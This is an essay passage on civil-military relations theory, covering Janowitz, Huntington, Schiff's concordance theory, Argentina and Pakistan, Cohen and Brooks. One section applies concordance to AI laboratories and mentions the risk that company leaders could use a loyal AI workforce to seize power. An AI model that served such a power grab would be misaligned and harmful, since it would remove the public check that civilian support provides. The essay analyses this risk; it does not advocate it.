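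The decline of the citizen-soldier was awkward for Janowitz's theory, although he had predicted it as early as 1959. He expected a fully professional force to become vital because a country might have to fight at once with whatever troops it had. He insisted that such a force need not be isolated, since it would still depend on the wider society for its technology. But relying on civilian engineers ties an army to society much less closely than drafting civilians does. The United States ended the draft in 1973, and the sociologist James Burk has objected that Janowitz never showed how to preserve the citizen-soldier's role without mass mobilisation. One possible answer was to make military service part of a voluntary national service scheme, but the idea never won enough political support.

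Australia's experience suggests that an army may be able to take on Janowitz's constabulary role without the social ties he expected to keep it under control. The article from the Australian Army Research Centre argues that the country's professional soldiers have moved away from the citizen-soldier model since the Vietnam War and have arguably diverged from society. It also finds that the Australian forces partly fit Janowitz's description of a constabulary force.

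### Why "subjective control" is the wrong label

Readers understandably apply Huntington's term "subjective control" to Janowitz. Janowitz wrote of "civilianizing" trends, and Huntington used the same word to describe subjective control. Janowitz also held that an army should resemble the society it serves, a view Huntington criticised.

But Huntington's term also meant that one civilian group gained power over the army at the expense of others, and Janowitz did not propose this. He wanted recruitment from the whole society, promotion within a professional career and officers who stayed out of party politics. He also attributed most of the civilianising he described to technology, which had changed the army regardless of what politicians wanted.

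Janowitz also wanted the military to keep some independence. According to the publisher's description of the 2021 reissue, *The Professional Soldier* discusses how to strengthen civilian control "while preserving professional military autonomy". A publisher's summary is weak evidence of an author's views, but Janowitz's argument about the limits that combat sets supports it. He wanted the army to keep its own structure of authority, which a communist party's political officers or a king's favourites would not have respected.

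Huntington could still have objected that "civilian values" are no more uniform than "the civilian interest". Janowitz reported that the split among officers mirrored civilian disagreements, and an army that imports those disagreements may end up fighting over them. Janowitz found the split more reassuring, because a divided officer corps has no single programme it could impose on the country. That is a fair point about coups, but a president would still have to wonder which of his generals agree with him.

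### Larson's preference and Feaver's doubt

Readers in the 1970s could already see the two theories as rival accounts of professionalism. Larson (1974), in *Military professionalism and civil control*, observed that American reforms after the Second World War strengthened external controls, such as administrative and political arrangements. Huntington and Janowitz both focused instead on controls inside the profession.

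Larson connected each theory with a tradition among American officers. He called Huntington's tradition radical because it came from officers' reaction against civil control. Janowitz's was the pragmatic and dominant tradition, which developed as officers adapted to that control. This history is awkward for objective control because it suggests that the demand for autonomy began as a complaint about civilians and later became a theory of how to obey them.

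Larson preferred Janowitz's kind of professionalism for the period after Vietnam, but he wanted institutions to move towards it cautiously. He warned that too much political sensitivity and integration would weaken officers' professional detachment and encourage political activism. Janowitz had ruled out partisanship from the start, but Larson was concerned about what the training might do to officers in practice. An officer who has spent years learning to judge the political effects of military action may find it hard to limit himself to giving advice when a government ignores him.

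Feaver criticized both theories in 1996. He argued that Janowitz's school supplied Huntington's chief opponents but gave essentially the same answer as Huntington, because it too relied on professionalism. Under both theories, civilians depend on officers to restrain themselves.

Janowitz could defend his model by arguing that civilians can do more to maintain his version of professionalism than Huntington's. They can change who enters the academies, send officers to civilian universities and take part in setting standards, whereas Huntington advised them to keep out of the profession's affairs. But these measures influence officers only indirectly and over many years, so they give a minister little help with a general who is resisting an order now.

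Feaver also noted that the work of soldiers and civilians was converging in the 1990s as the military took on non-traditional missions, while fewer political leaders had served in the armed forces or had personal connections with them. Some officers were openly scornful of President Clinton. Janowitz had expected similar work and closer social ties to develop together, so these trends are evidence against his forecast. They are weaker evidence against his advice, since he might have blamed the officers' hostility on the loss of those ties.

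Feaver has since urged scholars to focus on strengthening the norms that build trust in everyday dealings between civilians and the military. This is closer to Janowitz's interest in shared values than one might expect from Feaver's earlier criticism.

### The argument over officers' education

The most recent debate about Janowitz began with the wars after September 11, 2001. In *The Continuing Relevance of Morris Janowitz's The Professional Soldier*, Nielsen and Liebert (2021), who both teach at West Point, observed that American operations in Afghanistan, Iraq and Libya had cost more and achieved less than the country had hoped. They argued that the military should examine its own part in these results. In their view, it had learned too much from Huntington about applying violence and too little from Janowitz about its political effects.

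Their argument begins with the Prussian theorist Carl von Clausewitz, who held that military means are valuable only as far as they serve a political end. In her talk, Nielsen said that Huntington's officer speaks only of managing violence and his statesman only of political objectives, so nobody is left to connect the two through strategy. She also questioned Huntington's claim that military expertise is the same in every time and place. An officer trying to win over a village in Afghanistan, for example, needs to know a good deal about that village.

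Coletta and Crosbie (2022), in *Janowitz and Huntington*, replied that the two theorists were "better together". They defended objective control because it allows officers to give candid expert advice in a politically charged debate, whichever party holds the White House. If officers adjust their advice to what seems politically possible, a president may never hear what the military option requires. They did not object to teaching Janowitz, but saw no need to stop teaching Huntington.

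Nielsen and Liebert (2023), in *The Utility of Janowitz's Political Awareness in Officer Education*, answered that Huntington and Janowitz do diverge on officers' education and on "political virtue". They also thought Coletta and Crosbie had exaggerated how far political and military affairs can be separated. Nuclear strategy and counterinsurgency support this second point, because in both the method of fighting largely determines the political result. Coletta and Crosbie's concern still holds, however, because a general who understands politics thoroughly still owes the president an assessment that he has not softened for political reasons.

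The outcomes of the wars cannot show which side is right. Nielsen and Liebert acknowledged that the goals were inherently hard to achieve and that elected leaders and other parts of the government contributed to the failures, so it is unclear how much difference better-educated officers would have made. The exchange is also mainly about whether political awareness makes officers more useful, rather than whether it makes them more obedient. An officer who understands the political purpose of a war can serve it better, but he is also more able to conclude that his government has chosen the wrong purpose.

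## Schiff's concordance theory and its reading of AI laboratories

Janowitz wanted civilians to shape officers through schooling, recruitment and everyday contact, but like Huntington, he aimed to keep officers under civilian control. The political scientist Rebecca Schiff thought scholars had focused too much on control. In a 1995 article, *Civil-Military Relations Reconsidered*, and a 2009 book, *The Military and Domestic Politics*, she argued that an army is less likely to intervene in domestic politics when the army, political leaders and citizens agree on four matters concerning the army's role. She called this agreement concordance. The three groups may agree to keep soldiers apart from politics, as Huntington recommended, but they may also agree on a quite different arrangement.

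Schiff had two main criticisms of Huntington's approach, which she called separation theory. It drew largely on American experience, yet its supporters recommended it to every country. It also focused on institutions and neglected the history and culture that lead some societies to keep their soldiers at a distance and others to mix with them.

Anderson, a US Army major, found support for Schiff's first complaint in Huntington's later work in her master's thesis, *Civil-Military Relations and Concordance Theory* (1998). In *The Third Wave* (1991), Huntington advised the leaders of new democracies to purge potentially disloyal officers, move the army from the capital to the frontier and buy it "toys" to keep it content, measures that have little in common with leaving a profession to run itself.

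### The partners and what they must agree on

Schiff defines the military as the armed forces and their personnel. She defines political leaders by what they do, as anyone who represents the government and influences the army's composition, support and mission. A cabinet, a party leader or a monarch can fill the role, so concordance does not require democracy.

Schiff mainly adds citizens to the analysis. In Huntington's theory, political institutions mostly stand for civilians in general, whereas Schiff also asks whether ordinary people accept the army's role. Like Janowitz, she cares about the army's ties to society, but she does not recommend that soldiers become more like civilians.

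One matter for agreement is the social composition of the officer corps, or which parts of society officers come from. Officers need not resemble the population. Schiff gives the example of British India, where the army recruited from particular castes and classes that were socially distant from most of the peasantry. Anderson found the example awkward because India was then a colony, and it is hard to say that a nation under foreign rule agreed to such arrangements.

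The partners must also agree on the political decision-making process, by which Schiff means the channels for deciding the army's budget, size, equipment and structure. These can include an open parliament, a closed cabinet or a special committee that includes officers. Schiff looks for agreement on the process that best meets the army's requirements. Anderson would have preferred the nation's requirements as the standard, which seems sensible because a process can satisfy the army at the expense of everyone else.

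For the recruitment method, Schiff borrowed Samuel Finer's distinction between coercive and persuasive recruitment. In coercive recruitment, the state takes men and supplies by force. In persuasive recruitment, citizens believe that security, patriotism or some other national cause requires the sacrifice. Conscription can therefore count as persuasive if draftees accept the need for it.

Military style is the only one of the four indicators that Schiff did not take from earlier writers. It covers an army's appearance, its rituals, its guiding beliefs and the boundaries between its members and other people. *Concordance and Islamization in Civil-Military Relations* (Pitafi, 2021) repeats Schiff's example of the Israeli infantry uniform, which looks sloppy beside that of the American officer Janowitz described but suits Israeli culture.

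Schiff also used Israel to argue that agreement matters more than danger from abroad. External threats shape much of Israeli politics, but she credits concordance with keeping the army from intervening. The case cannot settle whether she is right, because Michael Desch's theory predicts the same outcome without concordance. He held that civilian control is strongest when a stable government faces an external threat, as Israel's does.

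### Argentina through the four indicators

Schiff's book applies the theory to India, Pakistan, Israel, the early United States and Argentina under Juan Perón. A decade earlier, Anderson had tested the theory on Argentina, where soldiers repeatedly overthrew governments between 1930 and 1983. He reasoned that if the theory was right, the partners should have disagreed about the four matters before democracy returned in 1983 and agreed about them afterwards. He had little direct evidence of what people thought, so he inferred it from political histories and social data.

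Before 1983, Argentina's officers all came from the military academies, had few ties to civilians and saw themselves as a separate class. Anderson found it hard to tell whether anyone outside the army objected. President Carlos Menem, who took office in 1989, opened the officer corps to people from other backgrounds and made promotion depend on examinations as well as seniority. Anderson could say only that the partners did not disagree about the change, which looked to him more like a government strategy to make the army manageable than a response to popular demand.

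The decision-making process changed more. For much of the earlier period, the army set its own requirements and took the money it wanted without needing anyone's agreement. After 1983, President Raúl Alfonsín tried to reform the armed forces and put officers on trial for human rights abuses. About a thousand officers were under suspicion, and mid-ranking officers led three revolts. Menem then pardoned the mutineers. But he also made one of the steepest military budget cuts in the country's history, reduced the number of generals and admirals by at least a quarter, and gave the Ministry of Economics control over military spending. The officers disliked these changes but accepted them.

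This sequence is a problem for Schiff's indicator. She expected agreement over budgets, size and equipment to matter, but Argentine officers tolerated deep cuts to all three and rebelled over the prospect of prison.

Recruitment explains even less about why the coups stopped, because it stayed the same. Argentina had conscription before and after 1983, and Anderson classed it as persuasive in both periods. Argentina moved to voluntary service only in 1995, well after the last revolt. Anderson also noted that most recruits came from a poor section of the population with little political influence, so their discontent might not have made a coup more likely.

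On military style, the army regarded itself as the guardian of the nation and justified its interventions as a duty to restore order, and many civilians accepted this view. Argentines described civilians who called on the army to remove a government as "knocking at the doors of the barracks". Anderson concluded that concordance on style was normal throughout the period of coups and broke down only between the plotters and the sitting government just before each coup.

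Anderson concluded that Schiff's theory fitted Argentina on the surface, but that other causes had brought the army under civilian control. Defeat in the Falklands war, the killings of the "dirty war" and economic failure had discredited military government. Huntington's approach of separation and professional training seemed to have worked after 1983, although Anderson doubted that it could have worked earlier. He thought that concordance might help to explain how a democracy keeps control of its army after gaining it.

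### Measuring agreement before a coup

Anderson's difficulties point to a weakness in the theory itself. Schiff's article did not specify how much disagreement makes a coup likely, or how to tell when the partners had reached concordance. Anderson proposed that disagreement between any two partners on any one matter could be enough to cause a coup attempt. The risk would rise as the disagreement spread to other matters, and rise further if soldiers and citizens both opposed the political leaders. This makes the theory easier to test, but it sets the threshold so low that most stable democracies would seem to be in danger, since generals and ministers regularly argue about budgets.

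A historian who already knows that a coup took place can nearly always find a quarrel that came before it. To avoid this, researchers would have to score each indicator in advance, using surveys, laws and parliamentary records, and then wait to see which armies intervened. They would first need to redefine recruitment, because Schiff counts it as persuasive when the partners have agreed on it, so persuasive recruitment is not separate evidence that they agree. Huntington's critics found similar circular reasoning in his claim that professional officers stay out of politics.

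It is also unclear whose agreement counts. Only a few senior officers deal with politicians, and in Argentina those officers were often politicians themselves. Anderson suggested limiting the theory to elites who can negotiate. He would ask them whether the army suits the threats the country faces, what role it should have in society and what kind of civilian control it should accept. These questions are better suited to a survey, but the change would remove ordinary citizens, the partner that most distinguished the theory from Huntington's.

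### Agreement on something undemocratic

The sharpest dispute about what concordance permits concerns Pakistan. Schiff's chapter *From military professionalism to coup d'etat* (2009) contrasts India, where the partners agreed, with Pakistan, where an early lack of agreement led to military interventions. Zulfiqar Ali replied in *Contradiction of Concordance Theory* (2014) that Pakistan's coup came from concordance, not from a lack of it. He counted two partners where Schiff had three, and thought that four indicators oversimplified the country's politics. He also accused her of imposing an American framework on Pakistan, the same complaint she had made about Huntington.

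Schiff answered in *Concordance Theory in Pakistan* (2015) that the Bengali community's alienation was a significant part of the missing agreement. She also denied that the theory was an American export, arguing that it takes account of each country's culture. Ali repeated his objections in *Pakistan, Military Coup, and Concordance*. Hussain accused Ali of factual errors and a lack of rigour in *Failure to Understand Military Intervention in Pakistan* (2018).

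Schiff's point about the Bengalis is reasonable, because a theory that includes citizens has to account for a large group of them having no say. But it also shows how flexible the theory is. Scholars can describe the same coup as concordance because many people welcomed it, or as discordance because the state had excluded a group. Both descriptions will remain possible unless researchers decide beforehand how to treat a divided public.

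Other tests of the theory on Pakistan have not resolved the matter. Bashir and Hanif (2020), in *Civil-Military Relations and Concordance Theory*, examined the years from 1988 to 1993 and found that the evidence did not support Schiff's claim. Pitafi compared Pakistan's 1999 coup with Turkey's failed attempt in 2016 and concluded that the theory broadly held. However, she tested it on whether a coup succeeded, whereas Schiff's theory is about whether the military intervenes at all, which includes failed coups.

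Most usefully, Pitafi infers from the cases of Pakistan and Turkey that agreement between soldiers and citizens can make a coup legitimate in the public's eyes, even when the government does not share in it. In Pakistan, the army and much of society shared a religious outlook, and the public accepted the coup. In Turkey, the government and a large part of the public were on the same side, and the coup collapsed.

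Schiff could reply that concordance needs all three partners, so an agreement that leaves out the government does not qualify. That answers the case of Pakistan in 1999, but not the case of a country where politicians, citizens and officers all accept that the army may veto certain policies. Under Schiff's theory, that arrangement counts as concordance as long as the agreement lasts. The theory is meant to explain when armies intervene, and it does not address whether the authority they respect is legitimate. Concordance can therefore exist without civilian control in the sense that Huntington, Janowitz and Feaver cared about.

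### Targeted partnership

Schiff later added targeted partnership, in which political leaders and senior officers cooperate closely on a particular strategy. It is narrower than concordance, which concerns the army's general place in society, and it is more about how well the two groups work together than about whether soldiers will seize power.

Michael (2017), in *"Targeted Partnership" and Beyond*, extended the idea using American and Israeli experience of fighting jihadist groups. A campaign against such a group can succeed militarily but miss its political goal if leaders have misunderstood the enemy. Michael argued that politicians and officers need to learn by diagnosing the problem together, which depends on open discussion between them. His argument resembles the case for teaching officers about politics, but in his account the learning also happens when officers and politicians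 meet, not only in the academy.

A government and an AI laboratory could form a partnership of this kind for one purpose, such as testing a model for dangerous capabilities, without settling their other disputes. But the arrangement would leave out the citizens, and officials who depended on the laboratory's expertise might find it hard to challenge what they learned from it.

### The four indicators applied to laboratories

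Schiff herself has extended her theory beyond armies. The last chapter of her 2009 book moves from the military-industrial complex to corporate philanthropy, and its publisher describes the result as a theory of "corporate concordance". When applied to a frontier laboratory, the theory puts the company in the army's place, alongside political leaders and citizens. The three parties disagree most clearly about who makes decisions and what kind of institution a laboratory is. They disagree least about recruitment, and it is hard to tell whether they agree on the composition of the staff.

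The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic was partly a disagreement over decision-making, because the two sides could not settle who should determine how the military used Claude. By contrast, a general who loses an argument over his budget knows which committee decided it. American AI companies make their own decisions about training and release, and the public influences them mainly as customers or through the legislators it elects. Schiff's criterion is whether the other partners accept this process, not whether it is democratic, and in the Anthropic dispute a major part of the government did not accept it.

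That evidence comes from one company and one kind of use, so it does not show that the government rejects how laboratories make all their other decisions. As in Argentina, the quarrel was not about money or equipment, the subjects Schiff lists under decision-making. Governments do not set laboratories' budgets, so an indicator designed around military budgets will miss much of what the two sides can disagree about.

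A laboratory hires its staff from an international market for people with scarce technical skills, and apart from visa rules the government has little say in whom it chooses. A state, by contrast, decides who may become a military officer and usually requires its officers to be citizens. Under Schiff's theory, a laboratory's staff could come from a few universities and a narrow range of backgrounds and still be compatible with concordance, provided that politicians and the public accepted it. But people who have never considered who works at a laboratory have not agreed to the composition of its staff, so an absence of complaints would be weak evidence of concordance, as it was when Anderson looked at Argentina's reformed officer corps.

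Schiff's persuasive recruitment is voluntary and also involves a belief that the country needs a sacrifice. Laboratories easily meet the first condition, because nobody has to work for one. The second is less clear, since a well-paid job with a share in the company's profits is not obviously a sacrifice. Some researchers may believe their work serves the public, but the salary makes it hard to tell how many would do it for that reason alone.

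Schiff's coercive recruitment includes the forcible taking of supplies. Laboratories, similarly, train their models on large amounts of text and images whose creators often gave no permission. The parallel is loose because nobody used force, but it suggests that agreement between laboratories and citizens should cover what the companies take from the public as well as whom they hire.

The theory is most helpful on style. One commentator on the Pentagon dispute treated Anthropic as an ordinary contractor, while another thought it answered to the constitutional order before any administration. These rival accounts of what a laboratory is imply different views of when its staff may refuse. Argentina's officers also claimed a duty to the nation above their duty to a particular government, which should caution anyone who puts the constitutional order first. Declining a contract is far from a coup,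 but in both cases outsiders have to judge whether the people invoking the higher duty are entitled to do so.

Opinion polls can supply the citizens' side of the comparison only if their questions cover the matters on which Schiff looks for agreement. A question about trust in AI companies measures general confidence, but someone who distrusts the companies might still prefer that they, and not the president, decide when to release a model. Support for "more regulation" does not show which body people want to do the regulating, or whether laboratory staff would accept its decisions. A better poll would ask the public, legislators and researchers the same question about release decisions, so that their answers could be compared. The argument over Pakistan is also a reason to report the results by group, because a national majority can conceal a minority that has had no say.

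Schiff built the theory to predict whether soldiers will intervene in domestic politics, and even full agreement would offer little protection against an accident. A government, a laboratory and the public could all agree that a model should be released quickly, and all be wrong about whether it was safe. Disagreement is also hard to interpret, because a laboratory has no troops with which to overthrow the government. The theory is more useful for the risk Forethought examined, that a company's leaders might use AI to seize power. But Argentina's military governments rarely tried to rule without substantial civilian support, which leaders with a loyal AI workforce might not need. Public disagreement would then be a much weaker obstacle to them than it was to Argentina's generals.

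## Whether objective control was ever practised

Schiff complained that Huntington had turned one country's experience into advice for every other. Many of Huntington's critics doubt that objective control describes even the United States. Some say that no government has ever fully practised it. Others say that none could, because nobody can reliably separate military decisions from political ones. A third group says that it produces bad results when officers and politicians try to follow it. These claims need different evidence, and the first and third can conflict, because an arrangement that was never in place cannot have caused a military defeat.

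### The Constitution as an obstacle

Huntington himself supplied some of the best early evidence when he argued in 1956 that the American Constitution obstructs the single chain of command that objective control needs.

The Constitution divides authority over the military in two ways. The president is commander in chief, but Congress declares war, raises and funds armies, and makes the rules for the forces. The federal government also shares the militia with the states, which appoint its officers and train it. The states' role mattered a great deal at first. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *U.S. Civil-Military Relations After 9/11* (2011) recounts that the country kept only a small regular army through most of its early history, and that the states raised soldiers for federal service in wartime.

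Huntington observed that the Framers feared politicians with military power more than officers with political power. An ambitious president might turn an army against the legislature or the states, whereas the country had no separate officer corps with interests of its own. The Framers therefore divided control of the army so that no civilian could monopolise it. This is a sensible precaution against a tyrant, but it leaves several civilian authorities competing for the cooperation of the same generals.

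Officers still have to deal with that competition. In its discussion questions for senior officers, the National Defense University asks them to think of situations in which the branches of government have conflicting authority over the military, and to say what they would do. Brooks describes an internal Pentagon memo from May 2019 that set conditions on sharing operational plans with Congress and required officials to provide a summary briefing instead of the plans. A defence official said the Pentagon's leaders wanted to preserve the chain of command and were concerned about congressional interference. They protected the executive branch's authority over the military by restricting what Congress, which also has authority over it, could see.

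Huntington's argument is stronger on neutrality than on autonomy, because the Constitution allows the president and Congress to leave training and tactics to officers. Only the record of how presidents have behaved can show whether they did so.

### What American presidents did

Feaver argued in 2003 that American civil-military relations during the Cold War did not follow Huntington's predictions, because professionalism did not stop officers from acting against civilian preferences. Politicians also monitored the military closely, which is hard to reconcile with a clear division of labour between the two.

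According to a note in the National Defense University reader, presidents since the beginning of the republic have not simply set goals and left the generals to run the war, with the possible exception of Woodrow Wilson in the First World War. During the Cold War, presidents and defence secretaries sometimes directed strategy and operations and sometimes did not, "with inconsistent results". The historian Andrew Bacevich, whom Brooks cites, saw more bargaining than division of labour between politicians and generals.

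Feaver and the historian Richard Kohn (2021) explain the mismatch. Officers learn Huntington's division of labour in their professional education and reasonably assume that it is the approved model. An experienced journalist summed up their expectation for Feaver and Kohn: "Civilians tell us where they want to go but leave the driving to us." Most civilian leaders have given the subject little thought, and those who have generally act on a different model, in which they draw the line between military and civilian matters wherever they want it at the time. They may move it because of a new technology, a president's personal interest or a story on social media.

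Each side then thinks the other is behaving badly. Officers want an early decision so that they have time to plan, while a president's advisers want a late one so that he keeps his options open. Officers see the delay as a failure of leadership, and civilians see the officers' reluctance to offer alternatives as stalling. Feaver and Kohn compare the two sides to newlyweds who each have a firm idea of the other's duties but have never discussed them.

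This is good evidence that objective control has never been fully in place in the United States. It also shows that officers believe the bargain promised them autonomy, but the politicians they work for made no such promise.

### Canada's one-sided bargain

The same thing happened in Canada, where the disagreement was more open. Peter Kasurak's *Huntington in Canada* argues that the Canadian forces have pressed for objective control since 1963, while governments and the public have mostly ignored them. For decades Huntington's book was the main source on professionalism in Canadian military courses, and for most officers it was probably the only one. Few officers read it thoroughly, and most knew it from excerpts and lectures.

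Kasurak searched professional journals and conference proceedings from 1971 to 2009 for what serving and retired officers had written about civil-military relations. He found 23 articles in 11 journals, along with two other sources, and identified their common complaints. He then examined each complaint through episodes in which it became acute, including the "civilianization" crisis, the inquiry into the conduct of Canadian troops in Somalia, and laws and programmes to make the forces more diverse. He concluded that subjective control had triumphed, because civilians repeatedly shaped the forces to match Canadian society.

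Kasurak's method is limited because officers who write articles about civil-military relations are probably unhappier with those relations than officers who don't, and because, as he acknowledges, he chose the episodes subjectively. But the laws and inquiries are on the public record, and they show governments overriding the military's wish for a separate culture.

Canada's civilians kept control of the military without ever accepting Huntington's terms, so objective control is not necessary for civilian control. But Kasurak also found problems of the kind Huntington predicted. Officers became alienated from the society they served and engaged in "shirking", which in this literature means pursuing their own preferences over those of civilians. It is hard to know how much of this came from civilian interference and how much from decades of teaching officers that interference was illegitimate.

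### Cohen's unequal dialogue

The political scientist Eliot Cohen, whom Huntington mentored at Harvard, went further and argued that civilians ought to interfere. In *Supreme Command* (2002), he called Huntington's view the "normal theory" of civil-military relations. *Fighting Men*, a review of the book in The National Interest, quotes his summary of the theory, which is that soldiers should have "as free a hand as possible in military matters". Under this theory, politicians set the objectives, provide resources, choose a commander and step back, returning only to replace him if he fails.

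Cohen tested this against four leaders who won their wars: Abraham Lincoln in the American Civil War, Georges Clemenceau in the First World War, Winston Churchill in the Second and David Ben-Gurion in Israel's war of 1948. All four did what a believer in the normal theory would call meddling. Tol (2003), in a review that shares the book's title, *Supreme Command*, quotes Cohen: "The difficulty is that the great war statesmen do just those improper things". Cohen added that they succeeded because they did them.

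He called their method the unequal dialogue. The leader learns enough about the war to ask his commanders hard questions on any subject, including technical ones. They reply bluntly and may argue, so that he hears the assumptions behind their plans. He then decides, and nobody doubts his right to do so. According to the Claremont Review of Books' *Supreme Command*, none of the four dictated to his officers, and all of them tolerated and even promoted men who disagreed with them. The dialogue could also produce large changes, as when Ben-Gurion forced his commanders to turn an insurgent force into a conventional army while it was fighting.

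The officers seldom enjoyed the dialogue. The Hoover Institution describes the leaders as prodding their subordinates, often to the point of exasperation, and Churchill's chief army adviser, Alan Brooke, filled his diary with rage at him. The Harvard Crimson (2002) reported that Cohen told an audience at Harvard that the dialogue was "not about bullying or intimidation" and that presidents should cultivate empathy for their commanders without deferring to them. The Claremont reviewer, however, allows that the four leaders might coax or bully, and Churchill's generals may not have seen a clear difference between dialogue and bullying.

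Vietnam is the usual warning against this style of leadership, because President Lyndon Johnson and his defence secretary, Robert McNamara, chose bombing targets themselves. Cohen thought people had drawn the wrong lesson. In his account, the two men interfered without conducting a dialogue. They never questioned the search-and-destroy operations on which the ground war depended, and they left General William Westmoreland in command for four years. In *Supreme Command*, Cohen argued that misreading Vietnam and the 1991 Gulf War had strengthened a version of the normal theory that weakened civilian control, deepened mistrust and even politicised the officer corps to some extent.

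His four cases cannot support the whole argument, because he chose leaders who won. A fair test would also include leaders who questioned their generals relentlessly and lost. His chapter on American leadership since 1965, "Leadership without Genius", helps a little by showing what happened when civilians asked too few questions. But presidential intervention during the Cold War had mixed results, which suggests that intervening is not enough.

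Cohen would probably agree. Classics of Strategy's essay *Civil-Military Relations* explains that he considers it almost always folly for a politician to dictate military action. He holds only that the whole field must stay open to civilian oversight, and that deciding when to use it is a matter of prudence. But many politicians lack prudence, and Cohen openly wrote about statesmen of unusual skill. With Huntington's rule, even a mediocre president at least knows what to do. According to a Royal Australian Air Force summary of a review by Patrick Garrity, Cohen's book seems to have influenced George W. Bush, whose wars do not obviously support the case for closer civilian involvement.

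### Whether anyone can draw the line

Cohen bases his view on Clausewitz's theory of war. He reads Clausewitz as saying that politics can affect any military action, however small, so no part of war belongs to officers alone. If Cohen is right, objective control is impossible as well as rare.

In Huntington's scheme, civilians state a goal and officers then work out how to reach it. General Martin Dempsey, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said in 2015 that officers spend decades learning to plan in this order, but that the chance of an elected official starting with a well-defined objective is "almost zero". Politicians instead ask what options they have and work backwards to an objective. Brooks, who quotes Dempsey, also cites the scholars James Golby and Mara Karlin, who point out that choosing a sensible goal often requires knowing the likely cost, duration and chance of success.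 The politician therefore needs military advice before he can give the guidance that is supposed to come first.

Military advice can also influence whether a war takes place. Karlin's *The Inheritance* (2022) recounts that before the Gulf War, Colin Powell, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs, asked for an enormous force to drive Iraq out of Kuwait. Brent Scowcroft, the national security adviser, believed that Powell had made the request large in the hope that the president would reject it and call off the operation. Scowcroft told the president to grant all of it, because he thought this was the only way to win the military's support. Scowcroft may have misjudged Powell's motives, but the size of a force is clearly a military question in Huntington's terms, and the answer could have decided whether the United States went to war.

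Military professionals also sometimes disagree with one another. When Bush considered sending more troops to Iraq in 2006, some distinguished officers favoured the "surge" and others opposed it. Feaver and Kohn ask which of these opinions was the "best military advice", as recent chairmen of the Joint Chiefs have called what they offer. A president in that position has to judge a military question himself, even if he does so only by choosing which general to believe.

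These cases show that nobody can fix the boundary between officers' and civilians' work in advance, though the two groups can still divide that work. Presidents leave most of what an army does to its officers, and most of it never becomes a political issue. But a president may take back control whenever a detail starts to matter. This arrangement is common and workable, but it is not objective control, because Huntington wanted civilians to recognise an independent military sphere and to treat entering it as a breach.

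### Brooks's three paradoxes

Brooks was more interested in what happens to officers who believe in objective control than in whether it exists. In *Paradoxes of Professionalism*, she argued that Huntington's norms undermine the political neutrality, civilian control and success in war that they are supposed to protect.

Huntington told officers to avoid politics, but according to Brooks his norms make some political activity easier. If everyone assumes that professionals are apolitical, senior officers may see no need to teach or enforce neutrality. Huntington also never clearly defined what counts as political. The US Army tells its members to act as stewards of their profession, which an officer could easily take as a reason to campaign publicly for a larger budget.

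Surveys suggest that many officers do not share Huntington's idea of neutrality. Researchers asked "elite veterans", who had served at high levels, what an officer should do if a senior civilian at the Defense Department requested something the officer thought unwise. In the late 1990s, 28 per cent considered it appropriate to leave the service in protest. By 2013, 63 per cent did, and 23 per cent thought an officer should resist an unwise order even at the risk of a court martial. The questions concerned unwise requests, not illegal ones, so they fall under Feaver's norm that civilians have a right to be wrong.

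Heidi Urben surveyed more than 4,000 active-duty Army officers in 2009. A quarter thought it appropriate for service members to criticise elected officials in public, and a third thought there should be no limits on service members' public political expression. In a later survey of West Point cadets and officers at the National Defense University, 33 per cent had seen military friends make rude comments about the president on social media. Gregory Foster, who taught at the same university, found that more than a third of the officers he surveyed would not regard mass resignations over government policy as a crisis in civil-military relations.

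All of these figures measure opinions or what people had noticed about their friends, and it is easier to express an opinion than to give up a career. Resignations in protest are rare enough that people still discuss whether General Ronald Fogleman's early retirement from the Air Force in 1997 was one. The rise from 28 to 63 per cent also comes from comparing two separate surveys of retired people, so it is weak evidence about how many serving generals would act. But it is reasonable evidence that decades of teaching Huntington have not produced agreement that officers should carry out lawful decisions they dislike.

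Officers also find it hard to stay neutral when politicians seek their political support. In 2017 President Donald Trump told troops at an Air Force base that they had liked him in the election, and later that year he urged a naval audience to lobby Congress for his programme. Brooks thinks that Huntington's norms leave a general with no good response. If he stays silent, the public may assume that he agrees. If he complies in the name of civilian authority, he helps the president use the military for party purposes. If he quietly delays, he covertly resists an elected leader. Huntington's model relies on civilians to keep the military out of party politics, and it gives officers little guidance when civilians fail to do so.

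The norms also protect civilian authority at the expense of civilian control. Brooks uses "authority" to mean the power to give orders that officers obey, while "control" also requires that military activity serve the purposes of elected leaders. A president whose army never disobeys him may still lack control, because he may not know what it is doing in his name.

Huntington allowed for some disobedience. In a passage of *The Soldier and the State* that Brooks quotes, he wrote that if a politician ordered something absurd by professional standards, on a matter with no political side, "the existence of professional standards justifies military disobedience." The condition is so strict that it may never apply, especially if Clausewitz was right. But officers who forget the condition will treat civilian questions as interference. Majorities in surveys from 1998 and 2009 thought that military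 leaders should insist on their own choice of units for operations abroad, rather than just recommend it. In the 2009 survey, 55 per cent agreed that civilians who tell the military what to do are often motivated mainly by party politics.

Brooks found the clearest recent example of this problem in Trump's first term. Trump gave commanders more freedom to order raids and air strikes, loosened the rules for using force in Afghanistan, Somalia and Yemen, and said that he was letting the military do its job. The military also released less information. From October 2017 the command in Afghanistan kept the Afghan security forces' performance and casualties secret, although the United States had spent more than $120 billion on reconstruction, much of it on training those forces. In April 2019 the command stopped assessing how much of the population the Taliban controlled. John Sopko, the inspector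 general for reconstruction, said that almost every measure of success or failure was now classified or no longer existed.

Trump chose to delegate, so nobody usurped his authority. Brooks complains that he wanted to reduce the country's part in the war, but the lack of information made it harder to tell whether his commanders were doing that. The example complicates the claim that objective control was never practised, because for a few years a president came fairly close to practising it in military operations. He was much further from it in politics, since his speeches to the troops would have appalled Huntington.

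Finally, Brooks argues that Huntington's norms make armies better at fighting battles but worse at strategy, which connects battles to political goals. Her main example is the 2009 review of the war in Afghanistan. General Stanley McChrystal, the commander there, pressed President Barack Obama for more troops and a full counterinsurgency campaign. Accounts of the review suggest that military leaders played down the political obstacles and paid little attention to options that might have served Obama's narrower aim of preventing terrorist attacks on the United States. Ten years later, McChrystal said that perhaps he should have accepted fewer troops. But he described the war as the civilians' responsibility and himself as a "technician" who had needed more forces for his part.

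An officer who thinks this way can win every battle and blame others for losing the war. Karlin often heard this view in her interviews with senior officers. When she discussed the Iraq war with cadets at a military academy, they blamed the defence secretary, Donald Rumsfeld, and two of his civilian deputies, but none of the cadets named a general. Most of them had been in kindergarten when the war began, so they must have learned this account from someone else. Karlin agrees that civilians deserve much of the blame, but she objects that officers who assign all of it to civilians have no reason to examine their own mistakes.

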